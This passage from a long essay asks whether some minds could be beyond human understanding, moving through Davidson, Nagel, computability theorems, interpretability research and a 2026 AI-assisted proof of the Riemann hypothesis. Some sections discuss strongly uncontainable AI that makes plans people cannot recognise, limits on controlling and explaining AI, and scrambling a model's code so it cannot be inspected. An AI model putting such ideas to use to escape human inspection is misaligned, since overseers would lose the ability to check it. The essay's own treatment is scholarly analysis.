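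Philosophers call this assumption the *principle of charity*. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* divides it into coherence and correspondence. Coherence is roughly the assumption that the speaker's beliefs mostly fit together logically, and correspondence is roughly the assumption that they are mostly true of the things around him. Suppose an alien clicks whenever it starts to rain. A charitable interpreter guesses that the click means "it's raining". If she allowed that the alien might be wrong about almost everything, the click could mean that the sun was out or that seven is an even number, and further observations wouldn't help her decide. Davidson therefore says that "charity is forced on us".

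Davidson infers that we could never have grounds for thinking that anyone's concepts or beliefs were radically unlike ours. But Jupiter had moons before telescopes gave anyone grounds for thinking so. Davidson would call this comparison unfair, since he thinks there is no more to having a belief than what an interpreter could in principle discover. Even so, the interpreter need not be human. Plutonians could interpret each other charitably, because they agree about most things. So Davidson gives us some reason to think that every mind could be interpreted by someone, but Deutsch needs the stronger claim that humans could interpret every mind.

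### People who never get past the age of nine

The American philosopher Thomas Nagel thought Davidson was committed to the view that we could conceive of anything that exists. In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), he calls this a form of idealism, the family of theories on which reality depends on minds. He imagines a world in which everyone has the permanent mental age of a nine-year-old and could never understand Maxwell's equations, the laws of electricity and magnetism. One of these people might hear an argument like Davidson's and conclude that nothing lay beyond what they could conceive. He would be wrong, because electricity would still obey Maxwell's equations. Other beings might likewise be able to understand things that we cannot.

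Edward (2009), in *Nagel on Conceivability*, complains that Nagel only explains why it is natural to think that some things might be beyond us. Nagel never discusses the appeal to Tarski, so he is like someone who argues against determinism by explaining why people believe in free will. The criticism is fair, but the appeal to Tarski doesn't rule out truths that only Plutonians could state.

Nagel's example doesn't show that we could identify a mind with which we had nothing in common. The nine-year-olds understand most of what a physicist says about lunch and the weather, so they can easily tell that she has a mind. Translation breaks down only when she discusses Maxwell's equations, and Davidson accepts that we can make sense of local breakdowns when most other translation succeeds.

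Nagel's example does undermine the idea that if we can recognise a mind, we can translate everything it says. The nine-year-olds can't understand everything the physicist says, though she can understand everything they say. Davidson mentions in passing that he will neglect possible asymmetries in translation, and this is one. Partial overlap is therefore enough for recognising a mind, and Rees needs no more than that. He said only that aliens or post-humans might grasp some things that we can't, not that they would have nothing in common with us.

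Even a complete translation might not help us understand. Edward imagines a child who knows how to play chess and sees a player resign. The winner explains that he could have forced checkmate in four moves, but the child can't follow the explanation, even with demonstrations on the board, and tests show that she never will. The explanation is too complicated for her, although she has all the concepts it uses, such as kings and moves. If the player who resigned had thirty possible replies at each of three turns, a full explanation would have to cover 27,000 sequences of play.

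Edward uses this to defend Davidson against the charge of idealism. Davidson says that our language can express any truth that another language can, and he can add that we might not understand the resulting statements. But if that is Davidson's view, it doesn't support Deutsch's claim that people could understand them.

Deutsch has a better reply to Nagel. He can deny that anyone who can ask for explanations would be permanently stuck. In 2013 someone put a similar objection to philosophers on the website AskPhilosophers. The questioner wrote that nine-year-olds are very clever and perhaps lack only the time and information to understand Maxwell's equations, and asked what would happen if someone kept a nine-year-old's brain for ever but went on learning. The philosopher Maitzen (2013) replied by asking why a brain with a finite capacity for storing information and calculating wouldn't also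 have a finite capacity for understanding. But a brain that can't hold every idea at once may still have room for any one of them. Maitzen would need to show that some ideas are too big for such a brain.

Nagel stipulates that his nine-year-olds never develop any further. That is enough to challenge Davidson's argument, because it is about what makes sense, but Deutsch can doubt whether such people could exist.

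### Would alien scientists discover the same science?

Charity works best when both sides live in the same world. The astronomer Carl Sagan expected that we could learn to talk to aliens because they would have the same mathematics and laws of physics, whatever their planet was like. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher rejected this. He argues in *Extraterrestrial Science* that science results from an interaction between nature and inquirers, so it depends on the inquirers' bodies, senses and societies as well as on nature. He concludes that we must presume the science of remote aliens to be inaccessible from our position.

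For example, a species that evolved in a dark ocean under miles of ice might develop an excellent theory of pressure and sound, but take thousands of years to discover that stars exist. In *Do aliens do physics?*, Whiteson (2026) suggests that aliens might differ from us more fundamentally, and might not even understand time and causality as we do.

Aliens might also have technology without much science. Literary Hub's *What If Aliens Don't Actually Do Science?* points out that the Egyptians built the pyramids with skills learned through practice and accident, thousands of years before modern physics. If a starship landed, we couldn't be sure that its builders had a theory of how it worked, or any physics for us to try to understand.

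None of this implies that we couldn't understand alien science once we had studied it. Rescher compares it to the science of the remote future, which is also inaccessible to us now. But if there are still scientists in a thousand years, they may well have brains like ours and understand their own work. A human physicist could learn the ocean-dwellers' theory of sound, and might find it an improvement on ours. Rescher gives good reasons to expect alien science to be unfamiliar and slow to learn, which is a much weaker claim than that some of its ideas are closed to us in McGinn's sense.

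### Knowing who will win without knowing the moves

A mind has to affect us somehow before we can recognise it. In a talk on Nagel's *The View from Nowhere*, Brierley accepts that some things may be beyond human conception, but adds that we can't form a specific idea of anything that has no physical effect on us or our instruments. A mind could have many such effects even if we couldn't translate anything it said.

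Dennett explained how we might recognise a mind from its behaviour. In a 1971 paper, he used a chess computer to distinguish three ways of predicting what a thing will do. A physicist could in principle predict the computer's next move from the voltages in its circuits, and a programmer could predict it from the program. An opponent usually assumes instead that the computer wants to win and knows the rules and the position of the pieces, and asks what it ought to do next. Dennett called this the *intentional stance*, and held that anything whose behaviour we can reliably and extensively predict in this way really does have beliefs and desires. The stance is charitable too, because it treats the thing as rational, but the opponent doesn't have to translate anything.

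When the computer plays better than he does, he expects it to make the best move but doesn't know what that move is. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American researcher who writes about the dangers of AI, calls this state of mind *Vingean uncertainty*, after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge. Vinge once tried to write a story about a human with greatly amplified intelligence, and the editor's rejection letter began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

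LessWrong's *Vingean uncertainty*, a page on a forum about reasoning and AI, explains the idea with the chess computer Deep Blue. If you could predict every move Deep Blue would make, you could play as well as it did by making those moves yourself. So when its programmers made it stronger than they were, they could no longer foresee its moves. But they still knew that it would try to win and would probably succeed. According to Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, we grow surer of the game's result even as we grow less sure of the next move.

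To show that these are separate kinds of knowledge, the LessWrong page introduces a second player, RandomBlue. At each turn, you write down how likely you think Deep Blue is to make each legal move, and RandomBlue picks its move at random according to those probabilities. Your expectations about the next move are the same for both players, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and to beat RandomBlue. Even if you always gave Deep Blue's actual choice a probability of one half, RandomBlue would match Deep Blue's choices for forty moves in a row only about once in a trillion games.

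If Deep Blue makes a move that looks terrible, you have probably missed why it is good, but the same move from RandomBlue probably is terrible. So you need to see how well something does to judge whether it is clever, because being unable to predict it isn't evidence that it is.

In chess, everyone knows what counts as winning. We would have to infer an alien's goals from its behaviour, and we might see goals where there are none. A stone that rolls to the bottom of a hill doesn't want to be there. If you build a wall across its path, the stone stops at the wall, whereas a hungry fox on its way to a henhouse will go round. We can reasonably credit something with a goal when it reaches the same result by different routes, even if we couldn't have found some of those routes ourselves.

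We might be able to recognise a mind even if the result also meant nothing to us. The LessWrong page describes a case in which we find a giant alien machine and have no idea what it is for. If it contains superconducting cables, we can still guess that someone wanted to move electricity efficiently, since power is useful for almost any purpose. This seems right, and it means we could recognise a mind without knowing what it ultimately wanted. But we can make the guess only because we know what superconducting cables do. If the machine relied entirely on physics we hadn't discovered, we might not be able to tell it from an unusual rock.

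### An air conditioner in the eleventh century

People who lose to Deep Blue can recognise checkmate because they know the rules. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, describes a more worrying case, in which we wouldn't recognise a winning plan even if we saw it. Suppose someone in the eleventh century wants to cool their house. They would understand a suggestion to bring in cold water from the river. But if you gave them a drawing of an air conditioner, they would have no idea why it should work.

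An air conditioner compresses a gas, which makes it hot, and lets the heat escape outdoors. The gas then expands, which makes it cold enough to cool the air inside. People in the tenth century didn't know how pressure affects temperature, or that electricity could power a motor. LessWrong's *Strong uncontainability* says that even someone who happened to imagine the exact blueprint wouldn't have expected it to cool anything. Yudkowsky calls an agent *strongly uncontainable* if it knows facts we don't and can use them to make plans that we wouldn't recognise in advance as successful.

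He applies this to powerful AI systems, and it may be a good reason to be careful with them. Such a system may still have limits. Chemists know the rules of their subject well enough to be confident that no mind, however clever, will turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reactions. But people in the tenth century were also fairly sure what was possible, and we may be wrong to think we are the first to find the true laws of nature.

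But the air conditioner isn't an example of closure, because what the people of the eleventh century lack is knowledge. They had brains like ours, and a baby born then and brought up today could learn to repair air conditioners. They fail to recognise the drawing as a solution only because nobody has switched the machine on or explained it to them. Once it was running, they would feel the cold air and know that it worked. After some lessons with a pump, which warms up when you use it to compress air, they could begin to understand why. Deutsch could therefore use the example himself.

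A chimpanzee could enjoy the cool air from an air conditioner, but no amount of teaching would get it to understand the machine. The LessWrong page leaves open whether a superintelligent machine might have powers that nobody could explain to us even after we had seen them at work. It rightly excludes the trivial sense in which we could understand anything by simulating another mind that understood it. Simulating that mind would not give us its understanding, just as the man in the Chinese room doesn't understand Chinese.

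If we met such powers, we would struggle to tell which position we were in, because either way we would see a plan that made no sense to us and then watch it succeed. If we asked for lessons and they worked, we would know that we had only lacked knowledge. If they failed, the teacher might have been bad at explaining, or we might have needed another century. The chess players in Edward's example can test the child and conclude that she will never understand, but they already understand the checkmate. To know that every future lesson would fail, we would need some general result about what minds like ours can do.

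## Do mathematical theorems show that some minds cannot be understood?

No number of failed lessons can show that every future lesson would fail. A mathematical proof might, and mathematicians have proved many theorems about what computers and formal systems cannot do. Some writers on AI cite these theorems as proof that people will never understand a mind much more powerful than their own.

A theorem would support Rees only if it were about explaining a mind, not just predicting it. It would also have to apply to people but not to the aliens or machines that are supposed to understand what we can't.

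### Will this program ever stop?

Some programs finish and others run for ever. Turing's 1936 paper contains, in effect, a proof that no program can tell which will happen in every case. Suppose someone claims to have written one, called Checker. Then:

1. We write another program, Contrary, which takes the text of any program as its input.
2. Contrary runs Checker to find out whether that program would stop if someone gave it its own text.
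3. If Checker's answer is "it stops", Contrary goes into an endless loop. If the answer is "it runs for ever", Contrary stops.
4. We give Contrary its own text. Whatever Checker's answer about Contrary is, Contrary does the opposite.

So Checker is wrong about at least one program, and we could catch out any rival to it in the same way.

In the early 1950s the American mathematician Henry Rice extended this *halting problem* to almost every question about what programs do. Suppose someone had a reliable test for whether a program will ever insult its user. To find out whether a given program stops, they could remove its ability to print and add a last line that prints an insult. The new program would insult its user exactly when the old one would have stopped, so the test would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. The same argument works for any behaviour that some programs have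 and others lack.

Turing and Rice ruled out only a single method that works for every program, so their results don't show that a mind running on a computer cannot be understood. Without such a method, we can still see that a program whose only line prints "hello" will stop. We also understand Contrary, which is how we know that Checker fails.

We can also understand a program without knowing whether it stops. A few lines of code can check the even numbers in turn, starting from 4, and stop at the first one that is not the sum of two primes. A student could explain every step. But the program stops only if Goldbach's conjecture is false, and mathematicians have worked on the conjecture for centuries without settling it.

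Deutsch's dilemma assumes that any limit on understanding comes either from a lack of speed and memory or from a difference in kind. The halting problem sets a limit of neither sort, because no computer of any kind could solve it, however much speed and memory it had. But this doesn't support Rees's argument, since aliens whose brains are computers couldn't solve it either.

The theorem does not strictly apply to real machines, because their memory is limited. A program with limited memory must eventually either stop or return to an earlier state, after which it will repeat the same cycle forever. An observer could wait to see which happens. But 300 bits of memory already have more possible states than there are atoms in the observable universe, so the wait could be too long to be practical.

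### A simple rule with no short cut

The British physicist Stephen Wolfram is known for studying patterns like this one, which he calls Rule 30:

```
....#....
...###...
..##..#..
.##.####.
##..#...#
```

If a cell and its right neighbour are both white, the cell in the next row takes the colour its left neighbour had. Otherwise it takes the opposite colour. A child could apply this rule, but the middle column looks so random that Wolfram's company used it to generate random numbers.

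Wolfram believes that nobody can work out the millionth row of Rule 30 much faster than by working out all the rows before it. He calls such processes *computationally irreducible*. His claim about Rule 30 was a conjecture, and in 2019 he offered a prize to anyone who could settle whether there is a shortcut for computing the middle column.

Other rules certainly have a shortcut. Under Rule 90, a cell turns black if exactly one of its two neighbours was black. Starting from a single black cell, row 1,024 has exactly two black cells, each 1,024 places from the middle, and the same pattern holds for every power of two. Anyone who knows this can write down such a row without computing the rows before it.

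If Wolfram is right about Rule 30, an alien with a faster computer would reach the millionth row sooner than we would, but with no less work. We could still easily understand Rule 30, since the whole rule fits in two sentences. We can even explain some of its patterns. For instance, both ends of every row are black, and the rule quickly shows why. We may only be able to explain why a particular cell in the millionth row is black by listing the steps that led to it, but the color of one cell is not a regularity. Similarly, biologists understand natural selection without being able to say which species will exist in ten million years.

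People can also sometimes predict an average without following individual cases. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies the theory of AI safety, did this for neural networks with random weights in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. The usual way to estimate a network's average output is to run many random inputs through it. They instead calculated the average and spread of the numbers at one layer, used these to calculate the same quantities for the next layer, and so on to the end, with finer corrections where they wanted more accuracy. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, their method beat the usual one by a factor of over 100 in some cases. These networks had not learned anything, so they are very different from minds.

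### Must a powerful mind be complicated?

In 2006 Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, investigated whether a simple program could be good at predicting almost everything. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, he considers endless sequences of 0s and 1s that some program can generate. A predictor sees the digits so far and guesses the next one. It counts as having learned a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes, and it has unlimited time, memory and data.

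He proved that a predictor able to learn every sequence whose shortest program is up to *n* digits long must itself be at least about *n* digits long. The proof resembles Turing's. For any predictor, we can construct a sequence that it always gets wrong, by running the predictor to get its guess for each digit and writing down the opposite. The program for this sequence is the predictor plus a few extra lines. So a predictor 500 digits long fails on a sequence whose program is hardly longer than 500 digits, and it can't learn every sequence whose shortest program is up to 10,000 digits long.

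Legg concludes that no elegant and highly general theory of prediction could be put into practice by a computer, and that developing highly general predictors must at some point become mainly a matter of experiment. The claim that a very powerful mind must be too complicated for us to understand goes further than Legg's conclusion.

Legg describes a predictor that shows why this doesn't follow. It has built into it the exact number of programs of up to *n* digits that go on producing digits forever. To make a guess, it runs all programs of up to *n* digits side by side until that many of them have produced enough digits. Then it copies one whose output matches what it has seen so far. The predictor is about as complex as the theorem requires, but a few sentences can explain how it works because nearly all of its complexity lies in that one number. No general method can find the number, for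 much the same reason that nobody can calculate all the digits of Omega.

The sequences that require a complex predictor are also extremely hard to compute. Legg proved that one short predictor can learn every sequence whose *n*th digit takes fewer than 2ⁿ steps to compute. A sequence can defeat this predictor only if infinitely many of its digits take at least that many steps, so no brain or computer could produce much of one. The short predictor would be too slow to be practical, because it tries every program up to a certain length. Real minds need short cuts and a great deal of stored knowledge, which may well make them complicated, but the theorem doesn't imply that.

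Legg also proved that, beyond a certain complexity, nobody can prove from a fixed set of axioms that a particular predictor can learn everything up to that complexity. If such proofs existed, a short program could search through all possible proofs until it found one for a predictor that can learn everything up to a complexity of, say, a million, and then print that predictor. The program would then be a short description of the predictor, which is impossible because a predictor that powerful has no short description. Legg estimates that this limit is around 1,000 binary digits, about what a computer uses to store 125 letters. Aliens who used the same axioms would face the same limit. But people can understand how something works without a proof that it will succeed in every possible case.

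### Does understanding a mind mean holding a copy of it?

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argues that people could not understand a superintelligent machine. In *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), he claims to prove that nobody can precisely and consistently predict what a smarter-than-human system will do, even if they know its goals. For example, people knew that Deep Blue was trying to win at chess but couldn't reliably predict its moves. But people may still understand a move afterwards even if they couldn't predict it.

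In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, Yampolskiy (2019) claims that for some decisions of an advanced AI, no explanation could be both 100 per cent accurate and comprehensible to humans. He imagines a neural network that uses a hundred facts about an applicant to decide whether to approve a mortgage. A list of all hundred facts and the network's weights would be useless to the applicant, but an explanation that mentioned only the two most important facts would be inaccurate, because the other 98 also contributed.

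But an explanation can leave things out and still be accurate. Suppose the applicant has no income, and the network would have turned her down whatever the other 99 facts were. Then "you have no income" is a good explanation. In other cases, dozens of small facts might add up to a refusal, and a short answer would be misleading. But someone might still find a concept that covers most of them, such as "unstable employment". Yampolskiy would have to show that for some decisions nobody could ever find such a concept.

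One of Yampolskiy's general arguments is that no human could fully understand a much larger mind, because a human can't have a separate state for every state of that mind. A human mind has only a finite number of states, while there is no limit to how many other minds might have.

Yampolskiy's counting is correct, but his conclusion follows only if understanding something means holding a complete copy of it. Suppose, as Deutsch did for the sake of argument, that a brain holds about a hundred gigabytes. A warehouse full of hard disks has far more possible states than that brain, but an engineer who understands one of the disks understands them all. By Yampolskiy's standard, she wouldn't understand them. Nor would a superintelligence fully understand another mind of its own size, since holding the copy would leave it no states for thinking about anything else. Holding a complete copy isn't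 sufficient for understanding either, since the man in the Chinese room memorises the whole rule book and still doesn't understand Chinese.

Yampolskiy also treats an explanation as a compressed copy of a mind, which has to be simpler than the mind but keep all the relevant information. Some strings can't be compressed, so he infers that some decisions can't be explained. But in the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), Michael Winer points out that a short program and a random seed are in principle enough to reproduce AlphaZero, a system that taught itself board games. The program would need to contain only the rules of the games and the training procedure. So AlphaZero is extremely compressible, but someone who had only the short program would have no idea how AlphaZero chooses its moves. Nobody can compress a string of random coin tosses, yet as Winer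 says, we can describe everything important about it by saying that it is random.

Another argument relies on the theorem, proved by the logician Kurt Gödel in 1931, that any consistent set of axioms for arithmetic whose proofs a computer can check leaves some true statements unprovable. Yampolskiy pairs the AI's decisions with mathematical statements, and explanations with proofs, and concludes that some decisions have no explanation. But anyone can prove a statement such as "this program, given this application, refused the mortgage" by running the program and writing down the steps. A statement that something *never* happens, for example that a program never stops, can be unprovable. Whether the decision was the best possible might also be unprovable, but that is a different question from why the program made it.

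Yampolskiy compares people to simple automata, which can't do everything a Turing machine can, however long they run. But he concedes that in theory, given infinite time, people are in the same class as a superintelligence. So he means that people would fail in practice to understand one, and Deutsch could agree with that.

The most technical result Yampolskiy cites is the Comprehensibility Theorem of Arthur Charlesworth, a computer scientist at the University of Richmond. Charlesworth asked whether humans could understand software with full human-level intelligence, if such software can exist. In a passage Yampolskiy quotes, Charlesworth (2014) says the theorem implies that no agent, human or artificial, can meet "a rigorous and deductive interpretation of the self-comprehensibility challenge". The theorem also covers agents that make mistakes, whereas philosophers who use Gödel's theorem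 to argue about minds usually have to assume that the mind is never inconsistent.

Yampolskiy infers that a system that doesn't comprehend itself couldn't explain itself. Rees had a similar worry about whether brains can understand everything about themselves. But the theorem concerns what agents can deduce about whether software is correct. Physiologists learned how the heart works by dissecting hearts, guessing what the valves were for and testing their guesses, not by deduction. One mind might also understand another that couldn't understand itself, just as a cardiologist can explain the heart of a patient who can't. The theorem applies to every agent, so it doesn't give aliens an advantage over us.

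Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, quotes Yudkowsky's remark that people call something impossible either because they have proved it from axioms or because they can't see any way to do it. Yampolskiy says he wants proofs, but he mostly lists reasons why he can't see a way for humans to understand AI.

### Finding the part of a network that matters

Some recent theorems are about the practical work of explaining neural networks. Researchers often look for a *circuit*, a small group of a network's units that can produce some behaviour by itself. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) analyses how hard it is to find circuits in multilayer perceptrons, simple networks that also form part of today's language models.

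It is easy to check whether a proposed circuit works on a given input by switching off all the other units and seeing whether the output stays the same. But every extra unit in the network doubles the number of possible circuits, and finding one below a given size is *NP-complete*. This means it is as hard as a large family of puzzles for which nobody knows a method that stays fast as the puzzles grow. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists. Finding a small circuit that works for every possible input is even harder. The search remains hard even if the network has only a few layers, or if researchers would accept a circuit close to the smallest.

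*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) gives a toy example of how a search for a circuit can go wrong. A network adds up the outputs of its units, each of which is 0 or 1, and reports whether the total is odd. One unit gives the right answer. Two others output the same irrelevant digit, so they cancel out. Removing only one of them makes the result wrong, so each seems essential, but removing both leaves the result right. The network also contains a fourth unit that gives the right answer when combined with just one of the two irrelevant ones. Someone could therefore find a circuit that works and still be wrong about which units the network needs.

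Adolfi and colleagues also found an easier task, which is to identify a working circuit and one unit it can't do without. You can put the units in a line and switch them off from the left. The network works at the start and fails once every unit is off, so at some point switching off one more unit must break it. By repeatedly halving the stretch that contains such a point, you can find one among a million units in about twenty tests. The units still on just before that point form a working circuit, although it may contain thousands of useless ones. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that some current methods are good at finding circuits like this, which would help explain why those methods often give interesting but unreliable results.

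NP-completeness concerns the worst case. Every fast method would fail on some networks, but the networks that people train may not be among them. Adolfi and colleagues say that trained networks could have a structure that makes the search easier, though they think the evidence so far is against it. They don't want their results to stop anyone from trying. Hadad and colleagues have since found circuits in image-recognition networks, together with proofs that each circuit matches its network across a whole continuous range of inputs. Circuits found by the usual sampling methods could fail after a tiny change to an input.

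Aliens with computers would face the same difficulty. Someone with unlimited time could try every possible circuit, so this is a practical limit.

### Does every striking pattern have a short reason?

The Alignment Research Center has proposed a conjecture that, if true, would help anyone trying to explain a mind. It builds on the mathematician Timothy Gowers's principle that outrageous coincidences in mathematics always have a reason. If 11 per cent of the digits of pi were 3s, instead of the expected 10 per cent, mathematicians would be sure there was an explanation.

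The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) makes this precise for *reversible circuits*, which here are made of logic gates, not units in a neural network. Each circuit turns a string of 3*n* binary digits into another of the same length, and no two inputs give the same output. Let P be the property that no input ending in *n* zeros gives an output ending in *n* zeros.

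Suppose *n* is 10. About a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit shuffled strings at random, each of these inputs would have a one in 1,024 chance of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros, so about a thousand would. The chance that none would is about e⁻¹⁰²⁴, or one in 10⁴⁴⁵, so a circuit is extremely unlikely to have P by luck.

But some circuits do have P. A circuit that flips every digit turns the final zeros into ones, so it has P for an obvious reason. The conjecture is that there is a fast program V that takes a circuit and a piece of advice, and then accepts or rejects the circuit, such that:

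- for every circuit that has P, some reasonably short piece of advice makes V accept it;
- for 99 per cent of random circuits, no advice makes V accept them.

"Fast" and "reasonably short" mean that V's running time and the length of the advice grow no faster than some fixed power of the circuit's size. The advice is supposed to describe whatever structure gives the circuit P. Since V may be wrong about a few circuits, the advice only has to be strong evidence, not a proof. If the conjecture required 100 per cent instead of 99, it would be equivalent to NP = coNP, a claim that most computer scientists reject.

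Jacob Hilton of the Center says that its researchers don't expect every coincidence to have a reason. If something should happen 1 per cent of the time, finding ten instances in about a thousand cases is no surprise. His colleague Eric Neyman reports that when they experimented with small circuits that had P, they could see at a glance why the circuits had it.

The conjecture is similar to Deutsch's claim that every regularity has an explanation, but it is precise enough for mathematicians to try to refute. It also concerns reasons that a computer can check, whether or not anyone understands them. The Alignment Research Center says it isn't looking for explanations that humans can understand, because it doesn't think it safe to assume that people will understand the structures that matter. For a model with 100 billion parameters, the advice might be billions of digits long. So even if something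 like the conjecture were true of AI models, Rees could still be right.

If the conjecture is false, Deutsch may have a problem, because some circuits might have P without any short evidence for it. He could reply that there is always a reason, since someone could check every input, but that would only be a list of cases, and nobody could complete it when *n* is 100. Such a circuit would show a striking pattern with no real explanation, for aliens or for us, although nothing about it would be supernatural. However, the Center allows that the conjecture might fail for a technical reason unrelated to explanations.

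Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, say that if the conjecture is false, inscrutable circuits may be common, and we should expect to find them inside AI models. They propose to test the conjecture on neural networks instead of logic gates. This requires random networks whose outputs are nearly independent of each other, like those of a random shuffle. They found that very wide and deep networks behave this way only if the function that each unit applies to its input averages to zero. The common function tanh meets this condition, but ReLU, also common, has to be shifted downwards first.

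As of late 2026, nobody seems to have proved or refuted the conjecture. The Center suspects that the conjecture cannot be proved even if it is true, because mathematicians might never be able to rule out that some circuit has P by luck. In his 2026 post, Winer says the idea is still part of the Center's plans. But he admits that the Center doesn't fully understand "a single non-trivial problem of this type", and that it would be a major warning sign if they kept failing to find good examples.

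Winer also discusses making programs unreadable on purpose. Most cryptographers believe that any program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody could feasibly learn anything from the code except which outputs it gives. This might be done to an AI model too, so the Center hopes to watch structure appear during training instead of searching for it afterwards. A scrambled mind would be close to what Rees needs, because whoever scrambled it might understand it perfectly when nobody else could. But that understanding would come from having the original code, and anyone else who got that code could study it too.

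### What kind of limit is each of these?

| What the result limits | Results | Would it also apply to aliens and AIs? |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Computational irreducibility; Yampolskiy on unpredictability | Yes for irreducibility. Unpredictability applies only to minds less intelligent than the one they are trying to predict |
| General methods | The halting problem; Rice's theorem; Legg on unprovability; Charlesworth's theorem; Adolfi and colleagues on circuits | Yes |
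| Complete description | Legg on complex predictors; Yampolskiy's counting argument | Yes, but a larger mind could hold a longer description |
| Explanation | None proved. The no-coincidence conjecture would be relevant if it turned out to be false | Yes |

The third row is the most promising for Rees, because there a larger mind has an advantage that might matter for explanation. Some minds might work like the billion-digit program, with no parts small enough for people to grasp. None of these theorems implies that such minds exist, but they don't rule them out either, so they don't help Deutsch. To prove it either way, mathematicians would first need an exact definition of a part that a person can grasp, and nobody has one.

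## What happens when machines find results that people cannot follow?

No theorem yet settles whether some minds have no parts that people can grasp. But computers have already produced results that nobody could follow at first, and we can look at what happened to them. These cases can't settle the dispute between Rees and Deutsch, because a result that people come to understand was never beyond them, and one that still baffles everyone after fifty years may yet be understood. We can still use them to find out what makes a result opaque and what people can do about it.

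### The Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines

Prime numbers become rarer as you count upwards, and a formula from calculus estimates how many there are up to any number. There are 78,498 primes below a million, and the formula gives about 78,628, which is 130 too many. In 1859 the German mathematician Bernhard Riemann made a conjecture which implies that this error never grows much faster than the square root of the number, which for a million is 1,000. He stated it in terms of the zeta function, which encodes the primes. The function has some obvious zeros, and the *Riemann hypothesis* is that all its other zeros lie on a single line in the plane of complex numbers.

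On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at the AI company Anthropic, released a claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with the company's model Claude. He published a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, reports that volunteers counted 175,187 files and around 819,000 theorems and lemmas. No paper explained the argument, and Alpöge admitted that he hadn't yet mastered large parts of it.

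His note said that a version in ordinary prose ran to more than 250,000 pages and was too unreadable to publish. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that three days later he wrote on X that this figure was a joke. The document was really about 60,000 pages long. He had aimed for length because he thought he couldn't make it readable anyway, and he thought most of it was probably unnecessary. The length of the first version is therefore poor evidence of how long an explanation has to be.

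Still, nobody was going to read it. At ten seconds a line, 17 million lines would take about 47,000 hours. Someone who works 2,000 hours a year would need nearly 24 years, and would have forgotten the beginning by the end. A thousand mathematicians could share the reading and finish in little more than a week, but each would have read only 17,000 lines, and none would know why the hypothesis is true. They would be in the same position as the eight billion people who carry out a language model's arithmetic.

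### Checking a proof that nobody has read

One day after the release, the volunteers who maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, declared that they had "full confidence" in the proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four things they had established:

1. The formal statement really is the Riemann hypothesis. It was already in Mathlib, where experts in number theory had vetted it.
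2. The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it and got the same result.
3. The code proves that statement and not a subtly different one. Two independent programs compared them.
4. Every step is valid. Several checking programs, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the whole proof. Two of them come with a proof that they cannot accept a false one.

The number theorist Michael Rubinstein ran his own checks at the University of Waterloo. He reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that an independent checker went through all 1,484,729 definitions and statements on which the main theorems depend and found no errors.

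None of this required anyone to understand the argument. A checking program would still have accepted the proof if Alpöge had replaced every name in it with a random string of letters. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, a leading figure in computer-checked mathematics, said, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in McBurnett, *After the heroes*, 2026).

Unlike the conjurer's audience, who can't see how the trick works, mathematicians can look at every step of Alpöge's proof, but there are too many steps. His proof is very close to an imaginary one that posed a problem for Deutsch, which was so long that people could check every line and still not see why the theorem was true. But Alpöge's colleagues shortened his proof within five days, and nobody could shorten or summarise the imaginary one.

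### From 24 years to five weeks

Volunteers began by deleting lines that the proof didn't use, but this helped little. In *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, a report for the Chinese outlet QbitAI, Jay (2026) says that one project could remove only about 8 per cent automatically and never got the result to compile. Then, on 25 November, Luke Sernau and other Anthropic researchers published a complete rewrite they had produced with Claude. It came in two editions, one with explanatory comments and the other as short as they could make it.

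| Version | Lines | Working time to read it at ten seconds a line |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 20 November | 17,507,967 | 24 years |
| After trimming by volunteers, 26 November | 13,737,791 | 19 years |
| Readable edition, including comments | 477,927 | 8 months |
| Compact edition, code only | About 76,000 | 5 weeks |

Dehaye (2026), who once worked on the zeta function himself, gives the line counts for the first three versions in *News from the front lines of AI disruption*. Rubinstein gives the figure for the compact edition and has checked it. The compact edition proves the same five theorems as the original, and six checking programs accepted it.

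Even the original was less mysterious than its size suggests. Jay reports that the final argument needs only 6.6 per cent of it. Most of the rest builds the tools for that argument, including a lot of established mathematics that nobody had yet written in Lean. A proof can be enormous in Lean even when people understand the mathematics. Many number theorists understand Andrew Wiles's 1990s proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, but Claude's proof of the theorem in Lean took 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems, according to Anthropic.

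Jay estimates that the compact edition corresponds to fewer than 1,300 pages of ordinary mathematics. But he scaled this down from the joke figure of 250,000 pages, and starting from 60,000 pages would give about 310. The compact code also packs more into each line than the original did, so both numbers are guesses at best.

### What mathematicians could explain by early December

People soon understood the outline. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an online guide, divides the argument into 14 components and sums it up in three steps, which are roughly these:

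1. Take a certain weighted sum over the primes up to *x*. There are long stretches, as far out as you like, in which this sum never rises much above the square root of *x*.
2. If the zeta function had a zero to the right of Riemann's line, the sum would have to break through that ceiling somewhere in those stretches. So there are no zeros to the right.
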